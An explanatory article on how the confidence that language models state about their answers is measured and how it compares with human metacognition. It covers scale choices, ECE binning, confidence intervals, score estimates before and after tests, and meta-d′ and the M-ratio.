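Dai and Wang altered the confidence scale in three ways and measured the effect with a ratio based on meta-d′. A higher ratio means the model's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, after accounting for how well the model does at the task.

They first varied the number of steps. The average ratio was 0.70 on a 0–5 scale, 0.77 on 0–10, 0.82 on 0–20, 0.77 on 0–50 and 0.76 on 0–100. Every model did best on 0–20, but the gain over 0–100 was small, from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.08 for Llama 3 8B, an older model they added for this comparison.

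A difference in precision between the scales can't explain this gain. A 0–20 scale has 21 steps, and a 0–100 scale has 21 multiples of five, so a model that always rounds to the nearest five on the longer scale could express the same judgments on either. The particular numbers seem to matter. On MMLU, multiples of five made up 94% of GPT-5.2's replies on the 0–100 scale but only 61% on the 0–20 scale. Dai and Wang note that psychologists usually find five to seven categories best for people, who get tired and need more effort to use a finer scale.

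They then raised the bottom of the scale to 20, 40 or 60, telling the model that this number meant no confidence. A floor of 20 made little difference. With a floor of 60, GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3-30B's from 0.62 to 0.43. The models didn't spread their replies over the new range. On the 0–100 scale, the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's replies covered about 12 points, but on the 60–100 scale they covered fewer than 3.

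The last test used irregular ranges. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of replies were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, at least 58% were, although only 7 of the 36 permitted numbers are multiples of five. Between 9% and 21% of replies on that scale were clearly outside the range, so some of the models were failing to follow the instructions, regardless of how well they could judge their own answers.

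### How rescaling can create an effect

To compare scales, Dai and Wang converted each reply $c$ on a scale from $l$ to $u$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{c-l}{u-l}$$

When confidence ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a rating of 95 becomes 0.95 on a 0–100 scale but 0.875 on a 60–100 scale. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right and always gives a rating of 95. It is overconfident by 15 points on the 0–100 scale and by 7.5 on the 60–100 scale. If it always gives 90, it is overconfident by 10 points on the 0–100 scale and underconfident by 5 on the 60–100 scale. An experimenter could easily conclude that raising the scale's minimum had made the model less confident, even though its ratings had not changed.

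The prompt defined 60 as no confidence, so the conversion turns a reply of 95 into 0.875. But a model might use 95 to mean a 95% chance, as people usually do, despite the prompt's definition. The converted value would then misrepresent the reply, and the reply alone doesn't show which meaning applies.

Rescaling can affect the meta-d′ results too. Dai and Wang counted a reply as high confidence if it was above 0.9 after conversion, or above 0.95 in an alternative analysis. With the 0.9 cut-off, a reply of 95 counts as high confidence on the 0–100 scale but low confidence on the 60–100 scale, where a reply must be at least 97 to count as high. A model that gave the same numbers on both scales could therefore get different scores. Rescaling probably doesn't fully explain the drop, since the models' replies did crowd together on the 60–100 scale. The AUROC would be a cleaner comparison because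 it depends only on the order of the replies, which the conversion doesn't change, but Dai and Wang report it only for the standard scale.

### Why clustering makes ECE unstable

Clustered confidence ratings make the ECE depend heavily on where its bins begin and end. For example, a model might rate half of its answers 90 and the other half 95. All of the answers rated 90 are correct, as are 80% of those rated 95. If both ratings fall in the same bin, average confidence is 92.5% and accuracy is 90%, so the ECE is 2.5 points. If they fall in different bins, the gaps are 10 and 15 points, and the ECE is their average, 12.5 points.

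Whether 90 and 95 share a bin can depend on how the bin boundaries are defined. Michael and colleagues' written description of their bins groups 90% with 95%, but their formula puts 90% in the bin below. This would hardly matter if replies were spread evenly over the scale, but 90 was the most common reply from two of Dai and Wang's models.

Dai and Wang's own figures show how large the problem can be. On MMLU with the 0–100 scale, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 with ten bins and 0.102 with twenty. They also tried bins that each hold the same number of answers, instead of covering the same width of the scale:

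| Model | Scale | ECE, bins of equal width | ECE, bins with equal numbers of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

The 0–20 scale looks clearly better calibrated when bins have equal width, but its advantage shrinks to 0.003 for both models when each bin holds the same number of answers. The table supports Dai and Wang's claim that the 0–20 scale makes ECE more stable, but it also suggests that about nine tenths of the improvement in calibration came from the choice of bins.

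Putting equal numbers of answers in each bin also has a problem. Gemini wrote 100 so often that these identical answers would have to fill more than six of the ten bins, and the order of the questions might decide which bin each one went into. The overconfidence score avoids this problem because it doesn't use bins.

### Half scales and listed options

The absinthe question from the first section gave people a scale from 50% to 100%, where 50% means an even chance and the answers need no rescaling. Dai and Wang's scales that start above zero look similar, but their lowest number means no confidence at all.

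That label can distort scores even on the ordinary 0–100 scale. Someone who guesses on a four-option question has a 25% chance of being right. If she writes 0 because she has no confidence in her guess, she is scored as 25 points underconfident. On a half scale with two options, guesses can only be scored as overconfident, not underconfident. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* cites research by David Ronis and Frank Yates (1987), who found that people's overconfidence depends partly on how researchers ask for the ratings.

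Listing the options also affects accuracy. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and always states 95% confidence. If it has to produce the answers itself, it gets 60% right and is overconfident by 35 points. If it can guess from four options when it doesn't know the answer, it gets 70% right and is overconfident by 25 points, even though its knowledge and stated confidence are the same.

With multiple-choice questions, unlike free answers, researchers can check whether the probabilities of the options add up to 100%. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models about each of four options separately, the totals averaged between 135% and 315%, depending on the measure and on whose turn contained the answer. In Wallsten and colleagues' experiment, people's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to roughly 100%. But two opposites are easier to keep consistent than four options,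 especially for a model that sees only one option at a time.

Michael and colleagues asked for the probabilities of all the options in one reply and rescaled any set that didn't add up to 1. If a model gave 0.9 to its chosen answer and 0.3 to each of three others, its confidence in the chosen answer would become 0.5. Had they asked only about the chosen answer, they would have recorded 0.9. They don't report how often they rescaled, so it is hard to tell whether rescaling contributed to the underconfidence they found on the easy multiple-choice sets.

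### Stated confidence on medical questions

Clustering also affects comparisons between stated confidence and token probability. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. Each model had to respond with only the letter of its answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100.

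The ratings were multiples of five, mostly above 80. GPT-3.5 gave its top rating to 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones. In all nine models, the answer letter's token probability had a higher AUROC (0.70 to 0.87) than stated confidence did (0.51 to 0.70).

Part of this advantage comes from the finer scale. Ties count as half in the AUROC, so a respondent that gives nearly everything the same rating can't score far above 0.5. Token probabilities rarely tie. Bentegeac and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a scale from 0 to 1, so the result isn't specific to the numbers 0 to 100.

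Bentegeac and colleagues' comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence may not apply to models that reason before answering. Michael and colleagues planned a similar comparison but found that once a model had written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning, the probability of the letter C was bound to be high. In the three models they could test, token probabilities were higher than stated confidence and usually slightly worse calibrated. Bentegeac and colleagues avoided this problem by forbidding any reasoning in their prompt, but people don't use the strongest models of late 2026 that way.

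### Confidence intervals

Researchers can also fix the confidence level and ask for a range, as in the Nile question. In *Overconfidence*, Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) found pronounced overconfidence when people gave ranges, but little general overconfidence on two-choice questions.

Models' intervals are usually too narrow as well. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of rough-estimate questions with answers in powers of ten, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave 99% intervals that contained the right answer about 65% of the time.

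The requested confidence level made almost no difference to how often GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer. They contained it 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90%, 59% when it asked for 95% and 64% when it asked for 99%. Epstein and colleagues propose that a model perceives only a slice of the range of answers it considers possible, which they call a perception tunnel. A simpler explanation is that the model gives intervals of its usual width whatever level the prompt requests, much as Gemini gives 100. Intervals that the researchers built from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities contained the answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at those three levels, so much of the uncertainty missing from the stated intervals was available in the model's output distribution.

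Newer models widen their intervals when asked for more confidence, but not enough. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked eleven models for 90% intervals on 1,000 forecasting questions, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage, and let them search news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained the outcome 79.1% of the time and GPT-5.4's 75.3%, while DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest figure, 61.5%. When the prompt didn't state a level, GPT-5.4's figure fell to 68.2%. Three slightly older models, tested at 80%, 90% and 95%, gave wider intervals at each step, but the share containing the outcome fell further below the requested level.

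Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) report the lowest figures, in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked models for population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. The figure for GPT-5.2 was 20%, averaged over different amounts of reasoning.

The wording may explain some of this. In the sample prompt, the model must give a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". In statistics, that phrase normally describes the sampling error of a survey, which for 500 people is at most about 4 points either way. A model could have reported a sensible margin for the survey without expressing its uncertainty about its own guess. A person with statistical training might do the same.

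Budescu and Du (2007) point out in *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments* that intervals and ratings use different measures of miscalibration, which also makes them hard to compare. Suppose a quantity varies around someone's estimate in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, but she believes it is 7. Her 90% intervals will contain the truth only 75% of the time. If she instead rates her chance of being within 5 of the truth, she will say 52% when the real chance is 38%. For a margin of 20, she will say over 99% when the real chance is 95%. The same mistaken belief makes her overconfident by 15, 14 or 4 points, depending on the question.

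### What survives a change of format

Clustering persists across almost every variation researchers have tried, including multiple-choice and free answers, irregular ranges and more random sampling. Overconfidence on difficult questions appears with both ratings and intervals, although the interval studies mostly used different questions from the rating studies.

The order of the models may also be fairly robust to the choice of scale. On all 13 of Dai and Wang's scales, GPT-5.2 had the highest meta-d′ ratio of the six main models, Llama 4 Maverick the second highest and Qwen3-30B the lowest. The evidence is tentative because of the impossible AUROC in the same study.

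The measured size of the overconfidence depends on the confidence scale, any rescaling and the bins, and so do small differences in ECE. A report that a model is overconfident by 15 points, or that one scale improves calibration by 0.03, is hard to interpret unless it states these choices. The advantage of the 0–20 scale is too small and too dependent on them to count as established.

Question format also gives a reason to doubt that overconfidence has the same source in people and models. Klayman and colleagues found that people's overconfidence mostly disappeared on two-choice questions. In Sun and colleagues' yes-or-no test, people were overconfident by only 4 points, but the models, all from before 2025, were far more overconfident, by as much as 60 points. The two-choice format left most of the overconfidence in those models, as it would if they repeatedly gave a few numbers near the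 top of the scale.

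## Estimating one's score before and after a test

Few of the experiments described so far gave people and language models the same test. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) did, and it asked both groups to estimate their total score before and after the test. Psychologists expect people's second estimate to be more accurate. The full results are much more mixed than those in a Carnegie Mellon University press story, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, which reported that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations.

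### What people learn by taking a test

*Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study* (Koriat, 1997) gives the usual explanation of why people estimate their scores more accurately after a test than before it. Koriat had people memorize pairs of words and judge how likely they were to recall the second word when they saw the first. He argued that people infer how strong a memory is from three kinds of cues, rather than sensing it directly, as an older theory held. *Intrinsic* cues are features of the material, such as whether the two words are related. *Extrinsic* cues are the conditions of learning, such as how often the person has studied the pair. *Mnemonic* cues come from the person's own experience, such as how easily the answer came to mind.

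Before a quiz, people can estimate their score from the topic, the rules and their general opinion of themselves. Afterwards they can also use their memory of answering each question (mnemonic cues). In an interview for the Psychonomic Society's *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Daniel Oppenheimer gives the example of someone who remembers having no idea about the third drawing in a guessing game but finding the seventeenth really simple. Similarly, *But I Was So Sure!* reports that in experiments on single responses, people's confidence is less accurate before they respond than after.

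Cues can also mislead. Koriat describes an experiment in which people studied unrelated word pairs for longer than related ones and remembered the unrelated pairs better. They still expected to do better on the related pairs.

Cash and Oppenheimer argued in 2024 that chatbots almost certainly have intrinsic cues, because their training text contains information about what is difficult. They also argued that chatbots almost certainly lack mnemonic cues, because chatbots have no feelings of ease or effort. If they are right, taking a test should help people judge their scores but shouldn't help a chatbot judge its own.

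### Three tests for people and chatbots

In three of their five studies, Cash and colleagues asked for score estimates both before and after the test. In Study 3, participants had 15 seconds to guess what each of 20 hand-drawn sketches showed. Study 4 was a 22-question trivia quiz on whether a number was higher or lower than a given value, such as whether more than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. Study 5 had 30 similar questions about an unnamed university, based on data that wasn't online.

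Each study began with a short practice round, in which participants learned the correct answers. They then estimated how many questions they would get right in the main round, answered those questions, rating their confidence in each answer, and estimated how many they had got right. In Study 5 they did this separately for three topics, and the totals here add the three together. Participants received no feedback during the main round.

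The researchers collected the chatbot data between May 2024 and March 2025, using versions that were free at the time. All of these models are far behind the best systems of late 2026. The last column of the table shows how far off the estimates were on average, counting overestimates and underestimates alike (the paper's term is "calibration error").

| Test | Respondent | Actual score | Estimate before | Estimate after | Average error, before → after |
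|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings (20) | People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 | 2.95 → 2.36 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 | 1.47 → 3.67 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 | 9.10 → 13.47 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 | 3.51 → 3.72 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 | 3.39 → 3.42 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 | 2.15 → 1.44 |
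| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 | 2.50 → 2.07 |
| University (30) | People | 15.45 | 17.96 | 16.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

### Who adjusted

The headline fits the drawing game well. People's estimates improved, while both chatbots became more confident and less accurate. Gemini recognized fewer than one of 20 drawings on average, then estimated that it had recognized 14.

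On the trivia quiz, the pattern almost reversed, with both Claude models' estimates improving while people's average error did not. People's forecast was about right on average, but after the quiz they lowered it by a question and a half, to fewer correct answers than they would have expected from guessing. On the university quiz, Haiku improved again, and people's improvement was only marginally significant (p = .07). Overall, people clearly improved in one study out of three, and Haiku improved in both of its studies. Of the ten combinations of model and study, error fell in three, rose in six and stayed about the same in one.

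In the press story, Trent Cash, the paper's lead author, describes a typical person who expects to get 18 right, gets 15 and afterwards estimates 16. The paper's averages for the drawing game and the university quiz somewhat resemble this pattern, but those for the trivia quiz don't. People lowered their estimates in all three studies, which made the estimates more accurate when they had started too high and less accurate when they hadn't. A general tendency to feel worse about a test after taking it would produce the same averages.

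The drawing game offers some evidence that people did more than shift their estimates uniformly. Their average estimate fell by only 0.23 drawings, but their average error fell by 0.59. If everyone had lowered their estimate by the same amount, the average error could have fallen by at most 0.23, so at least some people must have moved their estimates towards their own scores. The improvements by Haiku and Sonnet are all small enough that a uniform shift could explain them.

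### Knowing how this attempt went

If taking a test gives someone information about how it went, people who did well should give higher estimates afterwards than people who did badly. Cash and colleagues don't report that correlation, but their other figures are enough to estimate it. Write $x$ for a score and $e$ for the estimate of it. Across participants,

$$\operatorname{var}(e-x) = \operatorname{var}(e) + \operatorname{var}(x) - 2\operatorname{cov}(e,x)$$

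The paper gives the standard deviations of the scores and the estimates, and its t-tests imply the variance of their difference, so the covariance is the only unknown.

For people in the drawing game, the correlation works out at about 0.3 before the test and a little under 0.4 after it. Most of this small improvement seems to have come from people giving fewer extreme estimates the second time.

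On the other two tests, the correlation between later estimates and scores was no higher than about 0.1 in any group, whether of people or of chats with a model. On the trivia quiz, for example, people who had done well didn't give noticeably higher estimates than people who had done badly, and the same was true across chats with Claude. The estimates on these two tests improved only on average.

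Blaming people's metacognition for this would be unfair, because they got only 52% of the trivia questions and 51% or 52% of the university questions right, when guessing would have got 50%. Their trivia scores also varied no more than the number of heads in 22 coin tosses would. If the differences between people were mostly luck, no feeling of ease or difficulty could have revealed who had done well. Mnemonic cues could have been much use only in the drawing game.

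Koriat's own results are another reason to be careful about inferring from a worse estimate that a respondent lacks mnemonic cues. In his experiments, practice worsened people's calibration by making them more underconfident, but it also made them better at telling which words they would remember. He attributed this improvement to greater reliance on mnemonic cues. A respondent can evidently rely more on such cues and still misjudge its total score.

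### One model, a hundred participants

In Study 4, 110 people took the trivia quiz once each, and each chatbot took it 100 times. The analysis treats each chat as a participant, although chats with the same model differ mainly because of randomness in word choice. The standard deviation of the estimates made after the quiz was 3.78 questions for people and 0.66 for ChatGPT.

This affects the average error as well as the statistics. Someone who guessed 11 after every trivia quiz would have missed people's actual scores by a little under two questions on average, about half of people's own error. Giving nearly the same sensible estimate every time tends to keep the error low, and a single model does this more readily than a crowd. Haiku's average error was lower than people's (2.07 compared with 3.72) partly because one consistent respondent was being compared with 110 different ones.

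It also makes small changes look more certain. On the university quiz, people's average error fell by 0.56 questions and Haiku's by only 0.34, but Haiku's improvement was clearly significant and people's wasn't. The significance test shows that another hundred chats with Haiku 3.5 would probably give a similar result. Like Ghosh and Panday's 24,000 trials, it provides little evidence about language models in general. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that chats with one model are unlikely to be independent in the way that different people are.

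People, unlike the language models, earned one cent for each right answer in the main round and a bonus of five or ten cents for each accurate estimate of a score. The sums were small, but they gave people a reason to reconsider their first estimate.

### A transcript in place of a memory

By the end of the test, a person has a fading memory of the questions and how they felt to answer, while a chatbot still has the conversation, including its forecast, its answers and a confidence rating for each answer. It could base its second estimate on these without any information about how difficult the questions had been for it.

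The simplest way for a model to estimate its score after a test would be to add up its confidence ratings for each answer. If ChatGPT's ratings for its guesses averaged 80%, this would give 16 out of 20, close to its actual average estimate of 16.07. On the other two tests, its later estimates average 78% and 76% of the questions. These figures look like the high, round ratings that models usually give. Cash and colleagues collected both the ratings and the score estimates, so it would be easy to check this by comparing the two for each chat, but their main analysis doesn't include that comparison.

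A respondent that believes its own ratings should expect a score equal to their sum. But an estimate made by adding up the ratings would contain no new information and would only repeat their overconfidence. Treating that overconfidence as a failure to learn from the test would count the same error twice.

At least some people did not estimate their score by adding up their ratings. The lowest rating they could give on the trivia quiz was 50%, so 22 ratings had to imply a score of at least 11, but their average estimate was 9.69. Gigerenzer and colleagues also found that single ratings and totals disagree. This disagreement makes people's second estimate less consistent than a simple sum would have been.

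A chatbot could also just repeat its forecast. ChatGPT overestimated its score in almost every chat on the university quiz, so a change in its error equals a change in its estimate. The average change was 0.23 questions, and the paper's t-test implies a standard deviation of about 0.57. If all the estimates were whole numbers, ChatGPT's estimate must have been the same before and after the quiz in at least 60% of chats. This assumes that the t statistic is correct for ChatGPT, since the paper reports the same one for Gemini, where it doesn't fit the other figures. ChatGPT could have repeated the number visible in the chat or made the same judgment twice.

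Cash and colleagues caution that "similar outcomes do not necessarily imply similar processes". They suggest that people may be using true metacognition while models merely repeat the confidence judgments in their training text. When asked in the interview whether people and models use the same kinds of processes, Oppenheimer says that he and his coauthors may not entirely agree.

Comparing overconfidence on individual questions also doesn't settle whether the tests measure the same thing in people and models. In the drawing game, people and ChatGPT were most overconfident on largely the same words, with a correlation of .91. But sketches that are hard to recognize could mislead both equally, even if they judge their own performance in completely different ways. On the trivia quiz, people's overconfidence had no significant correlation with any model's.

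### Removing, swapping or marking the transcript

Researchers can edit a chatbot's record of a test in ways they can't edit a person's memory. They could delete the confidence ratings and keep the answers, or change every 80% to 60%. If changing only the ratings lowered the later estimate from 16 to 12, the model would be summarizing them. Deleting the forecast would test whether the model was repeating it. Researchers could also start a new conversation with only the questions, but they couldn't then separate the effect of losing the record from the effect, described earlier, of hiding the model's answers from it.

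*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) used a partly simplified version of this design, with no list of ratings to add up. It tested newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model first estimated its chance of solving one problem and then solved it. In a further prompt, it saw the problem and the answer it had given, but not its first estimate, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

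The later ratings were usually better calibrated. On mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.381 to 0.315 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.188 to 0.108 for Claude. On logic puzzles, it fell from 0.483 to 0.286 for GPT-5.4 but rose from 0.341 to 0.472 for Claude. On trivia, it hardly changed for either model. Kale's *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar but generally modest benefit across a wider set of tasks, including for five smaller open models.

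These results are good evidence that models can judge themselves better after answering. But they could do this by checking their written reasoning for mistakes, as a teacher might check a student's homework, which requires no memory of what solving the problem was like. This would also explain why their estimates barely improved on trivia, where there is little reasoning to check.

To test whether a model uses private information about itself when estimating its score, researchers could ask it to read another model's completed quiz and estimate that model's score. *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others*, a review of human research, describes mnemonic cues as unique to each learner, which should give people an advantage in judging themselves. If a model judges another model's quiz as accurately as its own, it probably has no such private information or doesn't use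 it.

Existing studies of single questions suggest that the advantage is small or absent. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had models from several families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, predict whether their own and other models' answers were correct. Models weren't consistently better at predicting their own. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* asked 20 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer particular questions. When one model answered yes and another answered no, the first was hardly more likely to do better on the question, after adjusting for the models' overall ability.

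Part of this is true of people too. Koriat notes that one person's judgments moderately predict what another person will remember, presumably because both can see intrinsic cues, such as which items are difficult. A swap should therefore test whether a test-taker's own judgments predict its performance better than these shared cues alone would.

Feedback is the third control. If researchers marked all of a model's answers, it could get its score right by counting, so they would have to mark half of the quiz and ask it to estimate its score on the other half. Gemini's result in the drawing game is already discouraging. After being shown the correct answers to five practice drawings, most of which it had probably got wrong, it still predicted that it would recognize ten of the next 20.

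Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested feedback more thoroughly. They offered models nine coding jobs in a row, each of which paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. They chose the jobs so that each model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each one. Earlier jobs and their results stayed in the conversation. By the ninth job, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%, including the estimates of the newest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1's estimates hardly changed, while Claude Sonnet 3.5's fell somewhat. Some models do learn from being told that they have failed, but less than their results justify.

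### Estimates during a longer task

Because an AI agent carries out a task in many steps, researchers can ask it for estimates along the way. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 difficult software repairs and three models that were at or near the frontier at the end of 2025. The table gives each model's average estimate of success.

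| Model | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | Finished patch | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Confidence fell during the work and jumped back up at the end. A separate agent, built on the same model, made each estimate, so this wasn't one agent growing doubtful and then relieved, as it might be in a person. The agents that judged unfinished work saw the steps so far and had instructions to look for signs of confusion. The agent that judged the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) didn't see the steps that led to it. The jump is easier to explain by what each agent could read than by anything the model had learned about itself.

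The fall in confidence wasn't much use as a warning either, because it was similar whether the repair eventually succeeded or failed. Estimates made before any work tended to separate successes from failures slightly better than those made from the finished patch, but with 100 tasks the differences weren't significant.

Kaddour and colleagues also had GPT and Gemini rate each other's patches in a small test of 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, which the researchers interpret as a preference for its own work. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. GPT completed more of the repairs, so both models may have rated its patches higher because they were better.

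Barkan and colleagues asked each of ten models to estimate its own chance of success after every step of 499 software tasks, and again after submitting its answer. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. For four of the ten models, the estimate after submission separated successes from failures significantly better than the estimate after the first step.

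Hathidara (2026) points out in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that an agent's confidence can predict success because the task is easy, because the agent is near the end, or because this attempt is going well. The first reason resembles an intrinsic cue, and the third is closest to what a person learns by taking a test. To separate the three, Hathidara had an agent attempt each task several times and compared its confidence in successful and failed attempts at the same task.

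The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, which Hathidara trained to predict its eventual success. After training, it could identify from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Cash and colleagues gave each model the same trivia quiz in every chat, which allows a similar comparison. The near-zero correlations between estimates and scores suggest that those older chatbots couldn't distinguish their good attempts from their bad ones.

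## Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

A model can be badly overconfident and still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, as Judge B was in the first section. This separation probably has more to do with metacognition than average confidence does, because a model can't produce it by giving the same confidence for every answer.

The AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and many studies of models use no other measure of this. Psychologists are wary of relying on it alone, because it also rises when the task gets easier. Their usual correction, the M-ratio, comes from signal detection theory, and they designed it for tasks quite unlike a trivia quiz. Three papers from 2026 handle that mismatch differently, and only one produces a ratio that means roughly the same thing for models as it does for people.

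### From a decision to a confidence rating

Signal detection theory describes how people choose between two possibilities when the evidence is noisy. Suppose someone reads sentences and decides whether each one comes from a conversation or a book. Each sentence gives her an impression of bookishness, which the theory treats as a number $x$. Sentences from books give higher numbers on average, but the two sets of numbers form overlapping bell curves. She answers "book" whenever $x$ is above a cut-off.

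Her hit rate $H$ is the share of book sentences that she calls "book", and her false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of conversational sentences that she calls "book". Her ability to tell the two apart is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If $H$ is 84% and $F$ is 16%, the $z$-scores are about 1 and −1, so $d'$ is 2 and the curves are two standard deviations apart. If she becomes reluctant to answer "book", the rates might drop to 69% and 7%, but $d'$ is still about 2. It measures her ability regardless of which answer she prefers.

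Now suppose she also rates her confidence in each answer as high or low. This is a second decision, about whether the first one was right, and it is tempting to score it in the same way. If she reports high confidence for 90% of her right answers and 60% of her wrong ones, the difference is

$$z(0.9) - z(0.6) \approx 1.28 - 0.25 = 1.03$$

Some psychologists have used this simple difference as a measure of metacognition. Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition* that this doesn't work because the formula requires two bell curves of equal width, and right and wrong answers don't form them. Her right "book" answers are the book sentences that landed above the cut-off, so the part of their curve below it is missing. Her wrong "book" answers are only the upper tail of the other curve.

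An example from *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) shows the size of the error. Someone with a $d'$ of 2 and no preference for either answer reports high confidence whenever $x$ is at least one standard deviation from her cut-off. She does so for 59% of her right answers and 14% of her wrong ones, and the simple difference is 1.3. If she lowers this threshold to 0.3 standard deviations, the figures become 90% and 61%, and the difference drops to 1.0. Her confidence draws on the same evidence in both cases, so a measure of how well she judges herself shouldn't change.

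The better measure, meta-d′, comes from Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*. They imagine an ideal observer whose confidence uses all the evidence behind the decision, and calculate what $d'$ this observer would need to produce the ratings that the real person gave. For 90% and 60%, with no preference between the answers, meta-d′ is about 2.0, nearly twice the simple difference. The M-ratio then compares it with the person's actual $d'$:

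$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

If her $d'$ for the sentences is 2, the ratio is 1 and her confidence reflects all the evidence she had. If her $d'$ is 3, meaning she gets about 93% right, the ratio is about 0.7. Fleming and Lau take a ratio like that to mean that 30% of the evidence was lost between the decision and the confidence rating. In Maniscalco and Lau's visual experiment, people's confidence was close to the ideal but significantly below it.

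The theory also shows why the AUROC needs correcting. With the same bell curves, an ideal observer who gets 73% of answers right has an AUROC of about 0.69, and one who gets 95% right has about 0.91, even though both use all the evidence they have.

### Quizzes without two classes

The M-ratio depends on several conditions that laboratory tasks usually meet. The observer decides between two classes of stimulus and bases confidence on the same evidence as the decision, or on something closely related. Researchers normally assume that the bell curves are equally wide. Fleming and Lau also assume that difficulty stays roughly constant, so that changes in accuracy and confidence come from noise inside the observer.

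Open-ended questions such as "What is the capital of France?" don't divide into two classes. The software Maniscalco provides in *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'* for calculating meta-d' needs a count of each response to each type of stimulus, which a trivia quiz can't supply. Four-option exams don't fit either, because questions whose correct answer is option A aren't a distinct type of question.

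Even on suitable tasks, the M-ratio has weaknesses. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on human data and found that many depended strongly on task performance. Most also had poor test-retest reliability, so a person's score on one day poorly predicted their score on another. *Measuring metacognitive performance* describes the M-ratio's dependence on performance as perhaps weak enough to tolerate, but its test-retest reliability as quite poor with the usual number of trials. The ratio can also take extreme values when $d'$ is small, because $d'$ is its denominator.

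### Three tasks that fit

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) avoided the mismatch by giving models tasks with two real classes. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply. Each model judged 20,000 texts in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

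The three models date from 2025 and are much less capable than the best systems of late 2026. GPT-5 ran with its default amount of reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ran with its reasoning mode off.

| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
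| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
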